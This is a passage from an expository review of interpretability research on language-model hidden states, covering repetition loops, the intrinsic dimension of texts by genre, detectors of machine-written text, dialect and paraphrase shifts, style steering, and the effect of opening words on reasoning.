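The clearest case of generation getting trapped is a model repeating a phrase endlessly. The repetition shows up in the hidden states as well as the text. Jaca and colleagues saw stripes and grids in their recurrence plots when the model wrote lists with a regular format, because the states kept passing through similar regions. A strict loop would be an extreme version of this pattern.

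Curvature is not a good detector of loops, since a loop can have any average angle from 60 degrees upwards if it goes round smoothly, or a smaller one if it is long. The number of directions is better. The participation ratio, which Hosseini and colleagues used for their grid walks, estimates it from the variances λ along the main directions:

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimension is 2 when two directions have equal variance, and 1.22 when one has 90% of the variance and the other has 10%. When a model repeats a three-token phrase and the states have settled, they cycle through three points. Three points lie in a plane, so the effective dimension can't exceed 2, however many tokens the model writes. A varied text of the same length would normally have a much higher value.

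Repetition should lower the effective dimension and randomness should raise it, so this measure should also separate repetitive text from very random text. Ugail and Howard's index does not separate them by itself, because both scored lower on it than reasoning did.

Whether a loop is an attractor depends on how hard it is to leave. If the model always picks the most probable token, it stays in the loop as long as that token continues the phrase. With random sampling, it can leave. If each token has a 99% chance of continuing the phrase, the loop lasts 100 tokens on average. But each repetition gives attention another example to copy, so that chance may rise. If the chance of leaving is 1% during the first repetition and halves with each one after that, the chances add up to only 2%, so the model will probably never leave.

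The full context never recurs, so a practical test would use only the recent tokens. A researcher could replace one word in the middle of a loop, see whether the model returns to the repeated phrase, and then try larger changes until it no longer does. The largest change the model recovers from would roughly indicate the size of the loop's basin of attraction. Running the test after 2, 10 and 50 repetitions would show whether the basin grows as the model repeats itself.

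## Do genre and style change the dimension of a text's hidden states?

The intrinsic dimension of a single text's token states varies with genre. In a comparison of more than 170,000 texts, medical papers had the lowest dimension, about 7.5, and amateur fiction had the highest, about 10.5. Much of the gap seems to come from how often a text repeats its words. It is unclear whether tone or formality also contributes. Two texts, such as a poem and a lease, could have the same dimension even if their states lie far apart in the space.

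### From medical papers to amateur fiction

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) ran 261,758 texts through Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa-base. The texts, written by people and by many language models, came from a public dataset for detecting machine-written text. Gemma and Qwen generate text, while RoBERTa is an older model for analysing text, in which each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They estimated the dimension of each text's last-layer hidden states with persistent homology, using the length of the shortest network that joins those states as points.

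They left out texts of fewer than 150 tokens, because estimates for short texts vary widely. They also dropped any text whose estimate was unstable or outside the range 2 to 18 in any of the three models. This left 172,750 texts, about two thirds of the original set. The second rule removes broken machine output, but it could also remove unusual human writing, such as a litany that repeats one line.

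| Group | Examples of sources | Average dimension in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | PubMed, arXiv | 7.5–8 |
| News and information | Wikipedia, CNN | 8–9 |
| Opinion, forums and fiction | Reddit debates, film reviews, short stories | 9–10.5 |

The sources' dimensions fell in nearly the same order in the other two models. Pedashenko and colleagues formed the three groups from the dimensions, so the groups were bound to differ in dimension. Their finding is that sources with similar dimensions also had similar genres.

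The estimator has to detect small differences. Quadrupling the number of tokens makes the network about 3.36 times as long at a dimension of 8, and about 3.51 times as long at 10.5. A small change in the spacing of the tokens can therefore shift a text from one group to another.

Earlier results did not show this pattern. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) used RoBERTa and found average dimensions of 9.5 for Wikipedia, 9.2 for Reddit fiction and 9.6 for Stack Exchange answers. They concluded that human writing in a given language has roughly the same dimension whatever its genre. In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B and also found a higher average for Wikipedia (10.7) than for fiction (10.2).

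Neither comparison included scientific papers, so neither contradicts the low values for science. But both found a higher dimension for Wikipedia than for fiction, while Pedashenko and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of model is unlikely to explain this, since Pedashenko and colleagues got nearly the same order with RoBERTa as with Gemma. Text length might explain it, since the human-written Wikipedia texts that Wei and colleagues used averaged 461 tokens and the stories only 153.

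### The same news at three reading levels

Pedashenko and colleagues also measured elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of 189 texts. The average dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced versions. They describe the texts as stories written by students, and conclude that genre matters more than proficiency because even elementary fiction has a higher dimension than science writing.

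However, the texts are news, not fiction. *OneStopEnglish corpus* (Vajjala and Lučić, 2018), which introduced the collection, explains that teachers rewrote articles from *The Guardian* for adults learning English. News therefore has a dimension between 9.5 and 12.5 in this collection, but between 8 and 9 in the main dataset. Versions of the same article differ in dimension about as much as medical papers and short stories do, which undermines the claim that genre is the stronger factor. The figure of 12.5 also needs checking, because the paper that reports it describes the advanced texts as close to fiction or slightly above it, and fiction averages about 10.5.

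Still, this is useful evidence about style, because the subject stays the same across the three versions and so cannot explain the rise. The wording changes, and with it the average length, which grows from 533 words to 820. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, rises from 0.42 to 0.56. This ratio normally falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so the advanced versions have a much more varied vocabulary.

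### Repeated words pull the dimension down

Across the main dataset, texts with more varied words had a higher dimension, and more repetitive texts had a lower one. The table gives some of the correlations Pedashenko and colleagues found.

| Property of the text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words within a moving window | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
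| Content words shared by neighbouring sentences | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Content words that occur more than once | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.61 |
| Linking words such as "moreover" | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Share of pronouns | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Texts with more linking words tended to have a higher dimension. Since linking words are typical of formal and academic prose, this is weak evidence against the idea that formality itself lowers dimension.

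Repetition plausibly lowers the estimated dimension because the hidden states of two occurrences of the same word tend to be close together. Pedashenko and colleagues found that tokens were, on average, closer to their nearest neighbour when that neighbour was another copy of the same token. Each repeated word therefore adds only a short link to the network, so the network grows more slowly as tokens are added, which lowers the estimate.

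File compression also relies on repetition, and texts that the gzip program compressed less tended to have a higher dimension (correlation just above 0.3). The relation is loose, so a text that gzip reduces to half its size could have a dimension anywhere from about 5 to 12.5.

#### Damaging the letters

In one experiment, Pedashenko and colleagues changed the repetition directly. They replaced a fifth of the letters with look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. In one version, they chose the letters separately each time a word occurred, so two copies of the same word usually differed. In another, they altered every copy of a word in the same way. In a third, they instead shuffled the inner letters of each word, again identically for every copy.

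| Text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.69 | 8.11 | 9.11 |
| Look-alikes, copies altered differently | 9.47 | 9.83 | 7.91 |
| Look-alikes, copies altered identically | 8.90 | 8.87 | 6.54 |
| Inner letters shuffled, copies altered identically | 11.17 | 10.25 | 9.14 |

The two look-alike versions are damaged about equally and differ mainly in whether repeated words still match. In all three models, the dimension was 0.6 to 1.4 lower when repeated words still matched. This is the best evidence that repetition affects the dimension, because the experiment changed the text itself rather than comparing texts that already differed.

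Repetition cannot be the only influence, because shuffling the inner letters of words preserved every repetition and still raised the dimension by about 2.5 in Gemma, nearly as much as the difference between science and fiction. The scrambled words probably break into more and rarer tokens. The paper describes the dimension as robust to changes that destroy meaning but preserve repetition, which fits RoBERTa's result for shuffled letters but not Gemma's or Qwen's.

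The effect of repetition is more extreme in generated text. Pedashenko and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-8B write 10,000 texts each at ten temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. At low temperatures, the version without chat training often got stuck repeating itself, and its texts had a very low dimension. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the repetition faded and the dimension rose quickly. The chat version repeated itself less, and the dimension of its texts rose slowly and almost linearly.

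### Dimension and predictability

Viswanathan and colleagues reported that texts whose hidden states have a higher dimension tend to have higher prediction error. Pedashenko and colleagues also found a correlation at first, but it became weak once they divided each text's prediction error by its number of tokens. Some dependence remained among texts with a very low dimension.

They also argue that the two quantities can vary independently in principle. The dimension depends only on the distances between hidden states, while the prediction also depends on the matrix that turns a hidden state into vocabulary scores. Doubling every vector that goes into this matrix doubles all the distances, so the network grows at the same rate and the dimension is unchanged. But the scores also double, which makes the model more certain. If two candidate tokens had scores of 2 and 1, they now have 4 and 2,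 and the first token's probability rises from 73% to 88%.

This argument rules out a fixed formula linking the two quantities, but they could still be correlated in trained models, so the measurement is the stronger evidence. Total prediction error grows with the length of the text, so if the total correlates with the dimension and the error per token barely does, the dimension probably varies with length, even among texts longer than 150 tokens. Abstracts and stories tend to differ in length, so part of the genre gap may be a length effect.

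### What steering shows

Pedashenko and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out which aspects of style go with a high or low dimension. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 features. Pedashenko and colleagues summed each feature's activity over all the tokens of a text, then correlated the total with the text's dimension. One feature in layer 25, most active in formal, self-contained exposition, had a correlation of −0.43. Another feature in that layer, most active in personal and opinionated writing, had a correlation of 0.40.

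Any feature that is common in scientific writing and rare in fiction will correlate with low dimension, even if it has no effect on dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues therefore used steering, adding a feature's direction to Gemma's hidden states as the model generated text. In a text about an old car with a fuel problem, adding a feature associated with low dimension led to the phrase "This paper examines potential causes", while adding one associated with high dimension led to a mention of "John, a 30-year restoration veteran".

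The steering experiment shows that the features can change a text's style. The reported results don't include the dimension of the steered texts, so they don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that steering confirms the features' effects on dimension as causal. The evidence linking style to dimension is still correlational.

One feature shows the risk of skipping this step. It was most active in arXiv papers and had a correlation of −0.31 with dimension. But when Pedashenko and colleagues steered Gemma with it, the model wrote something like a BBC news article that opened with a personal anecdote. If genre predicts dimension, that text should have a higher dimension than a scientific paper.

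The missing measurement would be simple to make. Researchers could generate texts from the same prompts with and without steering, trim them to the same length, and measure the dimension of an unsteered model's hidden states as it reads them. As a control, they could also steer with random vectors of the same size. Measuring at the steered layer would be less useful, because adding the same vector to every token's hidden state shifts them all equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

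Even a clear change might come from repetition, since some of the academic-sounding output repeats the phrase "this paper". Pedashenko and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict dimension from style features and measures of vocabulary. Its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the dimension in Gemma, and its two most important inputs measured lexical diversity rather than style.

### Sentences with the same words and a different structure

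Syntax had little to do with the dimension in this dataset. Among human-written texts, the correlation between the dimension and a measure of syntactic variety was only −0.10. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* that syntax does matter, but they measured the other kind of cloud, in which each point comes from the last token of a different sentence.

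Researchers tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on constructed sentences. In the first comparison, one set of sentences joined clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other set replaced each "and" with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. In every model, the hidden states of the nested sentences had a higher dimension in the later layers. The gap usually appeared around the middle layers, where the dimension of ordinary text peaks.

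The second comparison kept the meaning nearly constant. It paired sentences such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with versions whose main clause is interrupted, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting." The interrupted versions, which people find harder to read, had the higher dimension until about the peak. After that, the difference reversed in four of the six models and disappeared in the other two. A third comparison, between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, gave a small difference in the expected direction.

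Within the first two comparisons, the sentences share almost all their words and end in the same verb form, so neither vocabulary nor the variety of final words can explain the results. The results are therefore good evidence that sentence structure alone can change a dimension. They are also compatible with the weak effect of syntax in whole texts, because Baroni and colleagues measured how many ways sentences of one type differ from one another. Nested sentences could differ in more ways without the tokens within each sentence being more varied.

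To see whether the middle layers matter for nesting, Baroni and colleagues removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model's next word changed. In four of the six models, removing layers around the peak especially disrupted the nested sentences. This supports their view that these layers build sentence structure, but it does not show how building that structure raises the dimension.

### Detecting machine-written text

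Researchers became interested in the dimension of single texts while trying to recognise machine-written text. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that human writing had an average dimension of about 9 in several languages and about 7 in Chinese, while machine-written text in the same language was about 1.5 lower. Their detector classified text by applying a threshold to its dimension alone.

With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the dimension-based detector caught 40% of Wikipedia-style texts by GPT-3.5, while a detector from OpenAI caught 30%. After another program paraphrased the machine-written texts, the dimension-based detector still caught 41%, but OpenAI's caught only 16%. But the dimension-based detector needed texts of at least a few hundred tokens. On texts of 50 tokens, Wei and colleagues found that it ranked a human text above a machine-written one only 65% of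 the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the same unrelated passage to the start of every text made the dimension estimates more stable and raised this to 83%.

Newer models were a more serious problem. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) found that the detector remained stable on text from GPT-3 models but failed completely on GPT-4o. They suggest that hidden watermarks in GPT-4o's output might be responsible, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that newer models repeat themselves less. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) still lists intrinsic dimension among detection methods, but notes that researchers dispute whether anyone can reliably identify individual machine-written texts.

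The gap in dimension between science and fiction can be as large as 3, compared with the original gap of 1.5 between human and machine text. A detector threshold chosen on stories could therefore also flag human-written medical papers as machine-generated.

The detector's errors on student essays fit the results for reading levels. It wrongly flagged 26% of essays by non-native speakers of English but fewer than 1% of those by native speakers. Tulchinskii and colleagues present this as progress, because two other detectors flagged more than half of the non-native essays. After GPT-4 polished the non-native essays, the detector flagged 8% of them, perhaps because the edits made their vocabulary more varied.

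### Separating style from vocabulary and topic

How often a text repeats words is partly a matter of style. A medical paper repeats "insulin" because a technical term has to keep its meaning, while a novelist might avoid using the same noun twice in a paragraph. So if repetition explained the whole difference in dimension between genres, genre would still affect the dimension, but only through word choice. Whether a story and a report would still differ in dimension if they repeated words equally often is an open question.

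Researchers could answer this question by choosing 100 events, such as a flood or a drug trial, and asking several people to write about each one as a research report, a news item and a first-person story. All the texts about an event would contain the same facts, and every text would be the same length, perhaps 500 words. People should do the writing, because machine-written text can have a different dimension for reasons unrelated to genre.

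An editor would then prepare two versions of each text, one that uses the same word each time a person or thing recurs and one that varies the words. If only repetition matters, reports and stories might both average 8 in the repetitive version and 10 in the varied one. If narrative or personal tone has its own effect, stories should score higher than reports at the same level of repetition.

Comparing texts about different events within one genre would measure the effect of topic. Comparing two people's reports of the same event would show how much the dimension varies when genre and topic stay the same. A genre effect would need to be clearly larger than that variation.

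## If only the wording changes, how far do hidden states move?

Changing only the wording usually doesn't move the average of a text's hidden states far. In the middle layers, a sentence in standard English and the same sentence in a dialect have very similar averages. But a simple classifier can tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, and models answer questions written in the dialect less accurately. Small shifts can matter, but it is hard to tell from averages which ones do.

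### Comparing the same content in two forms

In the paired design, a researcher collects texts in two versions with the same content, runs both versions through a model and pools each version's hidden states at every layer. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two pooled states and average it over many pairs, which gives one value per layer. Because the content is the same, topic can't explain the difference between the versions, as it could if the researcher compared sonnets with leases.

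The result means little without a baseline. Suppose a pooled state is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one that every text shares, one of length 3 for content, and one of length 1 for style. The similarities then depend heavily on the length of the shared part.

| Pair of texts | Shared part of length 6 | Shared part of length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different style | 0.978 | 0.9997 |
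| Different content, same style | 0.804 | 0.9975 |
| Different content, different style | 0.783 | 0.9972 |

A similarity of 0.978 looks like near identity until one sees that unrelated texts score 0.783. A ratio gets around this:

relative shift = (1 − similarity of paired texts) / (1 − similarity of unrelated texts)

The relative shift is 0.1 in both columns because style accounts for one tenth of the squared distance between two unrelated texts (1² out of 1² + 3²).

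*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) makes a simpler correction by subtracting the average similarity of unrelated sentences from that of sentences and their translations. The difference was especially large in the middle layers. Subtraction doesn't fully remove the shared part's effect, since in the example it gives 0.196 in one column and 0.0025 in the other. But *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* also reports that English paraphrases have low similarity in early layers and high similarity in central ones, while the similarity of randomly paired sentences stays at zero in every layer. So the rise in the middle layers seems to follow meaning.

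Pairing two versions of a text doesn't control for their tokens or length. If one version has 12 tokens and the other 15, the fifth token of one has no natural counterpart in the other. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses mean pooling for this reason, and acknowledges that averaging hides differences between individual tokens.

Paired texts can also differ in meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities.

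Even a trivial rewording can change the result, though. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of one instruction to count repeated tokens, where the correct answer was 10. One wording produced 14, two produced 8 and two produced 10. The researchers also decoded the top-ranked number from the hidden state entering layer 26, which was 10 for two wordings and 8 for the other three. However, one wording with a decoded 10 produced 14, and one with a decoded 8 produced 10.

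### Dialect, noise and translation

Yang (2026) applied the paired design to English dialects in *The Dialect Tax*. One collection pairs tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with versions that people rewrote in standard English. (The paper uses SAE to mean Standard American English, not sparse autoencoder.) The other pairs standard English texts with rule-based conversions into AAVE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Yang ran both collections through nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, with and without instruction training, and mean-pooled the hidden states.

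The similarity between versions was low at the embedding because the versions use different tokens. It rose quickly to a high level in the middle layers and dropped again near the output. Yang attributes this drop to the model preparing its next-token predictions.

The same arch appeared when Yang randomly replaced, dropped, inserted or capitalised characters in the standard text, and when Yang translated the text into six other languages, so the arch is not specific to dialect. In the last layer, dialect versions stayed closer to the originals than 10 of the 11 other alterations did.

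Part of the arch may have nothing to do with meaning if the averages include the first token, whose state can become extremely long in the middle layers. That long state would act like the longer shared part in the example. Curves for unrelated texts would show how much of the rise this explains.

Yang did measure the similarity of unrelated documents, using a separate embedding model that produces one vector per text and is designed to compare meanings. The average similarity was 0.41. With this baseline, the tweets have the following relative shifts.

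| Alteration of the standard English tweets | Similarity | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing 5% of characters | 0.956 | 7% |
| AAVE version | 0.92 | 14% |
| Dropping 15% of characters | 0.840 | 27% |
| Translation, depending on the language | 0.534–0.872 | 22–79% |

The rule-made dialect versions had similarities above 0.98, so their relative shift was below 4%. This is partly because the rules leave most words unchanged.

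#### The closest version does the most damage

Yang then tested whether similarity predicts accuracy, using questions on mathematics, logic, planning and programming. AAVE versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, whereas noise and translation lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yet in the last layer the AAVE versions were the most similar to the originals. Eight larger or newer models, including GPT-5.5, all scored lower on AAVE in a separate test, by 1.5 to 5.7 points.

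Averaging the hidden states may hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a question has 100 tokens whose states have equal lengths and are all perpendicular to one another. If one state is replaced by another of the same length that is perpendicular to all 100, the old and new averages still have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If that token was the word that says whether to add or subtract, the model could get the answer wrong even though the average had barely moved. Rewriting may also have changed the meaning of a few problems, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to dialect.

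Yang trained a linear classifier to recognise a question's dialect from the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer. It was right at least 99% of the time in all nine models. The classifier can succeed even when hidden states are very similar on average across dialects, because a small shift can still go in the same direction every time.

Token boundaries are an obvious suspect. A standard tokenizer might treat "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three, and AAVE texts used about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. Yang therefore made the models read everything character by character. The classifier's accuracy fell to 86% in the worst case but stayed above 94% in the other eight models. The gap in question-answering accuracy widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the tokenizer splits words cannot be the whole explanation.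 (The spelling and length of the texts still differed, of course.)

By another of Yang's measures, the two versions are far apart. It compares how training would adjust the model's parameters to predict each text better. The adjustments had an average similarity of 0.35 between the AAVE and standard versions of a question, compared with 0.57 between two unrelated questions in standard English. Dropping 15% of the characters gave 0.36. The measures probably disagree because the adjustments depend most on tokens that the model predicts badly, which is where dialects differ, while pooling mixes those tokens with all the others.

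### Keeping the word and changing its use

Dialect pairs keep the meaning and change the tokens. Researchers can also keep one word the same and change how the sentence uses it. The word they measure is then tokenised the same way each time, but the meaning changes.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used this approach to look for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Their sentences contain words with both a standard and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". They collected 2,835 sentences in English, 4,527 in Hebrew and 1,259 in Russian. They then analysed the hidden states of these words at layers 9 and 20, using sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features.

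For each feature, they took the share of slang uses in which it was active and subtracted the share of literal uses in which it was active. They listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. The overlap is very unlikely to be chance, but it's small. At layer 20, another 30 features were on two lists and 210 were on only one, so most of what distinguishes slang in this model is specific to one language.

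Some of the shared features favour words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag", while about half have no obvious connection to informal language. At layer 20, the ten feature directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.15, nearly eight times their typical similarity to random features. Kialy and colleagues call them a geometrically coherent subspace, although a cosine of 0.15 is an angle of about 81 degrees, so the directions are still mostly separate.

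Calling a car "sick" is praise, while calling a person sick means they are ill, so the two sentences differ in more than register. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast also includes differences in meaning, topic and emotion, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate register from these.

#### The shape of a metaphor's path

Using the same word in both sentences also allows a comparison of whole trajectories through the layers, since both start from nearly the same embedding. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared 25 pairs such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes" in five models, from GPT-2 small to gpt-oss-20B. They asked whether the hidden state at "crushed" changes with a different rhythm from layer to layer when the word is a metaphor.

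They reduced each hidden state to a single number, its coordinate along the direction that best represents the average difference between metaphorical and literal updates. This turns a depth trajectory into a curve with one value per layer. They then compared the curve with a wavelet, a short ripple, at every position and a range of widths. A narrow ripple matches an abrupt change between neighbouring layers, and a wide one matches a slow drift over many layers.

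At each layer, they squared the response at each width and divided each square by their total, so the shares add up to 1. The conditional scale entropy is the entropy of these shares, calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when only one width responds and ln 25, or about 3.2, when 25 widths respond equally. Doubling every update leaves the shares unchanged, so the measure depends only on how the state's movements are distributed over the layers, not on how far it moves.

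Metaphorical uses had higher entropy over a run of layers in all five models.

| Model | Layers in the model | Positions with higher entropy for metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 2–8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 5–13 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0–12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 5–11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24 | 0–13 |

In GPT-2 medium, the difference averaged only 0.017 over those positions, while the entropies ranged from 2.2 to 3.1. At the best position, 18 of the 25 metaphors had higher entropy than their literal partners. In 200 pairs from ordinary published and spoken English, the effect was about half as large relative to the variation between pairs. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller there because most everyday metaphors are so familiar that they need little reinterpretation.

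Where the effect appears depends on the direction chosen in the first step. With the direction from the 25 constructed pairs, the effect in the 200 natural pairs appeared at positions 0 to 4. It moved to positions 5 to 10, in line with the original result, only after the researchers estimated a new direction from the natural pairs.

Word order makes their controls weaker than they look. The hidden state at "crushed" can contain information about "The weight" or "The news", but not about the box or the hopes, which come later. The subject alone can hint at a metaphor. But one control compares "The knife cut the bread" with "The surgeon cut through the multiple layers of tissue" to check whether complexity alone raises the entropy. The added complexity comes after "cut" and cannot affect the state at that word, so finding no difference there is little evidence about the effect of complexity.

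A second control used ten sets of sentences with the same meaning, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors had higher entropy than the literal sentence and did not differ from each other. This is closer to the right comparison, but the two metaphors in this example end in a noun and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, so grammar could also explain the pattern. A fairer literal sentence would be "She is a fast runner", which also ends in a noun.

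### Adding a style to the hidden states

Recorded differences can't show whether a model uses them. Kialy and colleagues therefore averaged their ten shared directions at layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at each token that Gemma generated:

new state = old state + α × informal direction

They tried six values of α between −150 and 100, with 20 sentence openings in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini scored each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). As α increased, formality fell in all nine languages, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51.

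Six of these languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) were not used to find the features. The average formality of completions in these six fell from 0.548 to 0.245 over the full range of α. A comparison with random features suggested that the effect is specific to these directions. The Russian and Hebrew completions also used native slang rather than translated English slang, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than a list of English words.

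GPT-4o-mini's scores warrant some caution. They correlated at only 0.62 with human ratings of completions in four of the languages, and nobody checked them in the other five. About 10% of the completions also switched language, mostly to English.

#### One writer's habits

If a model can represent informality as a direction, it might represent one person's style the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. They paired each text a person had written with a version by GPT-3.5, such as two headlines for the same article. They then took the last token's hidden state for both versions and trained a classifier for each person at each layer.

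Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a real text above a generated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores were above 0.85 in every layer and rose with depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal style is present throughout the network and easiest to separate in the later layers.

But every comparison is also between a person's writing and GPT-3.5's, so a classifier could succeed by recognising GPT-3.5's style, without learning anything about what distinguishes one person from another. Two people's headlines for the same article would be a better comparison.

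Zhang and colleagues also averaged the differences for each person and added the average to the hidden states while the model wrote. This worked best from about layer 15 onwards. The output's overlap with what the person had written rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers and from 0.251 to 0.283 for rewritten tweets, but barely changed for abstracts (0.2056 to 0.2060). A plausible reason is that abstracts leave less room for personal habits.

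One such vector came from a person who wrote headlines about child safety, often using a colon followed by "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". The tokens closest to the vector were a colon, "ips", "for", "What" and "Need". The researchers then had GPT rewrite the old headlines with exclamation marks and recalculated the vector, and the steered model ended its headline with an exclamation mark. When they removed the colons from the old headlines instead, the model's headline no longer had a colon. This is a good test because the subjects of the old headlines stayed the same, but it covers only one person, and the style tested is largely punctuation.

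### Swapping the state between two framings

Two prompts can also share a question and differ only in how they frame the task. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions with instructions to identify either the correct option (support framing) or the incorrect ones (elimination framing). The answer key is the same for both framings.

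The researchers padded the instructions to the same length and ended every prompt with an extra token that the models had never seen in training. This token had no meaning of its own and was at the same position in both prompts, so they could compare its hidden states across the two framings. In Qwen, the states for the two framings were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers, and less separate again towards the end.

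Some separation is to be expected, because the instructions use different words and ask for different output, usually one option rather than three. The model predicts its next token from the last state in the prompt, so the separation could reflect the form of the coming answer as much as a different way of processing the question.

Gao and colleagues also copied the extra token's states from one run into the other, at layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM, without changing the prompt. The table gives the percentages before and after copying for 17 MMLU subjects and a set of Chinese medical questions. Overlap is the share of questions answered correctly under at least one framing that were answered correctly under both.

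| Model and questions | Support accuracy | Elimination accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

In all four rows, both accuracies are higher after the swap than either was before it. The swap therefore does more than transfer one framing's behaviour to the other, since that should move each accuracy towards the other one. The model may now draw on both framings at once, because the other tokens still carry the original instruction. Part of the rise in overlap follows from the higher accuracies, since two sets of correct answers tend to overlap more as they grow.

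Replacing the state with zeros or random numbers changed the responses much more than the swap did, so the content of the swapped state matters. The extra token matters too, because the same swap hardly changed the responses when made at the last ordinary token of a prompt without the extra one. That makes it harder to generalise from this experiment to the prompts people normally write.

### An opening word that changes what follows

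Even a smaller change in wording can have a much larger effect if it comes at the start of the model's own answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. A base model has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chat or reasoning assistant.

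With no fixed opening, Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. When its answer had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, solved 75%. The opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

Longer answers alone do not explain this. The successful opening made Olmo's answers longer, but some other openings made them about twice as long again and gave worse results than using no fixed opening.

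The training data appears to explain this effect. In one of the later stages of Olmo's training, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written solutions that work through a problem at length. To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated that stage of training. Answers that had to begin with "Chicken" were then correct 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data, when the model tended to make up a problem about chicken nuggets. Answers that had to begin with "Okay" were still correct 38.3% of the time after the edit, probably because the model had already learned the association at an earlier stage.

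This experiment changes the training data directly, so it is strong evidence that a word's effect depends on the kind of document in which it usually appears, and need not depend on its meaning.

Wang and colleagues also compared the hidden states of Olmo's answers with states from its training documents. After the most successful openings, more of the nearest neighbours came from reasoning traces. They then inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs. All the insertions brought the states closer to reasoning traces at first, but only those in the first two paragraphs kept them there for the next 128 tokens. Accuracy was 38% without any insertion, rose to between 69% and 71% with insertions in the first two paragraphs, and fell to between 23% and 30% with insertions in paragraphs three to six.

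The model writes different text after each opening, and text that resembles a reasoning trace should have hidden states that resemble one. A lasting difference in hidden states therefore doesn't show that the opening word itself pushed the model into a reasoning region where it stays. To separate the effect of the opening from that of the later text, a researcher could put the same fixed paragraph after each opening and compare the states as the model processes it. If the states still differed 128 tokens later, the opening would have a lasting effect of its own.

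### A direction or a switch?

These experiments suggest two accounts of style. On the first, a hidden state is roughly the sum of a content part and a style part:

state = content + style

On the first account, changing the style moves every text's hidden state in the same direction by the same amount. On the second, where the state ends up depends on the content, and a change in wording may do almost nothing until the state crosses a border, after which the model behaves quite differently.

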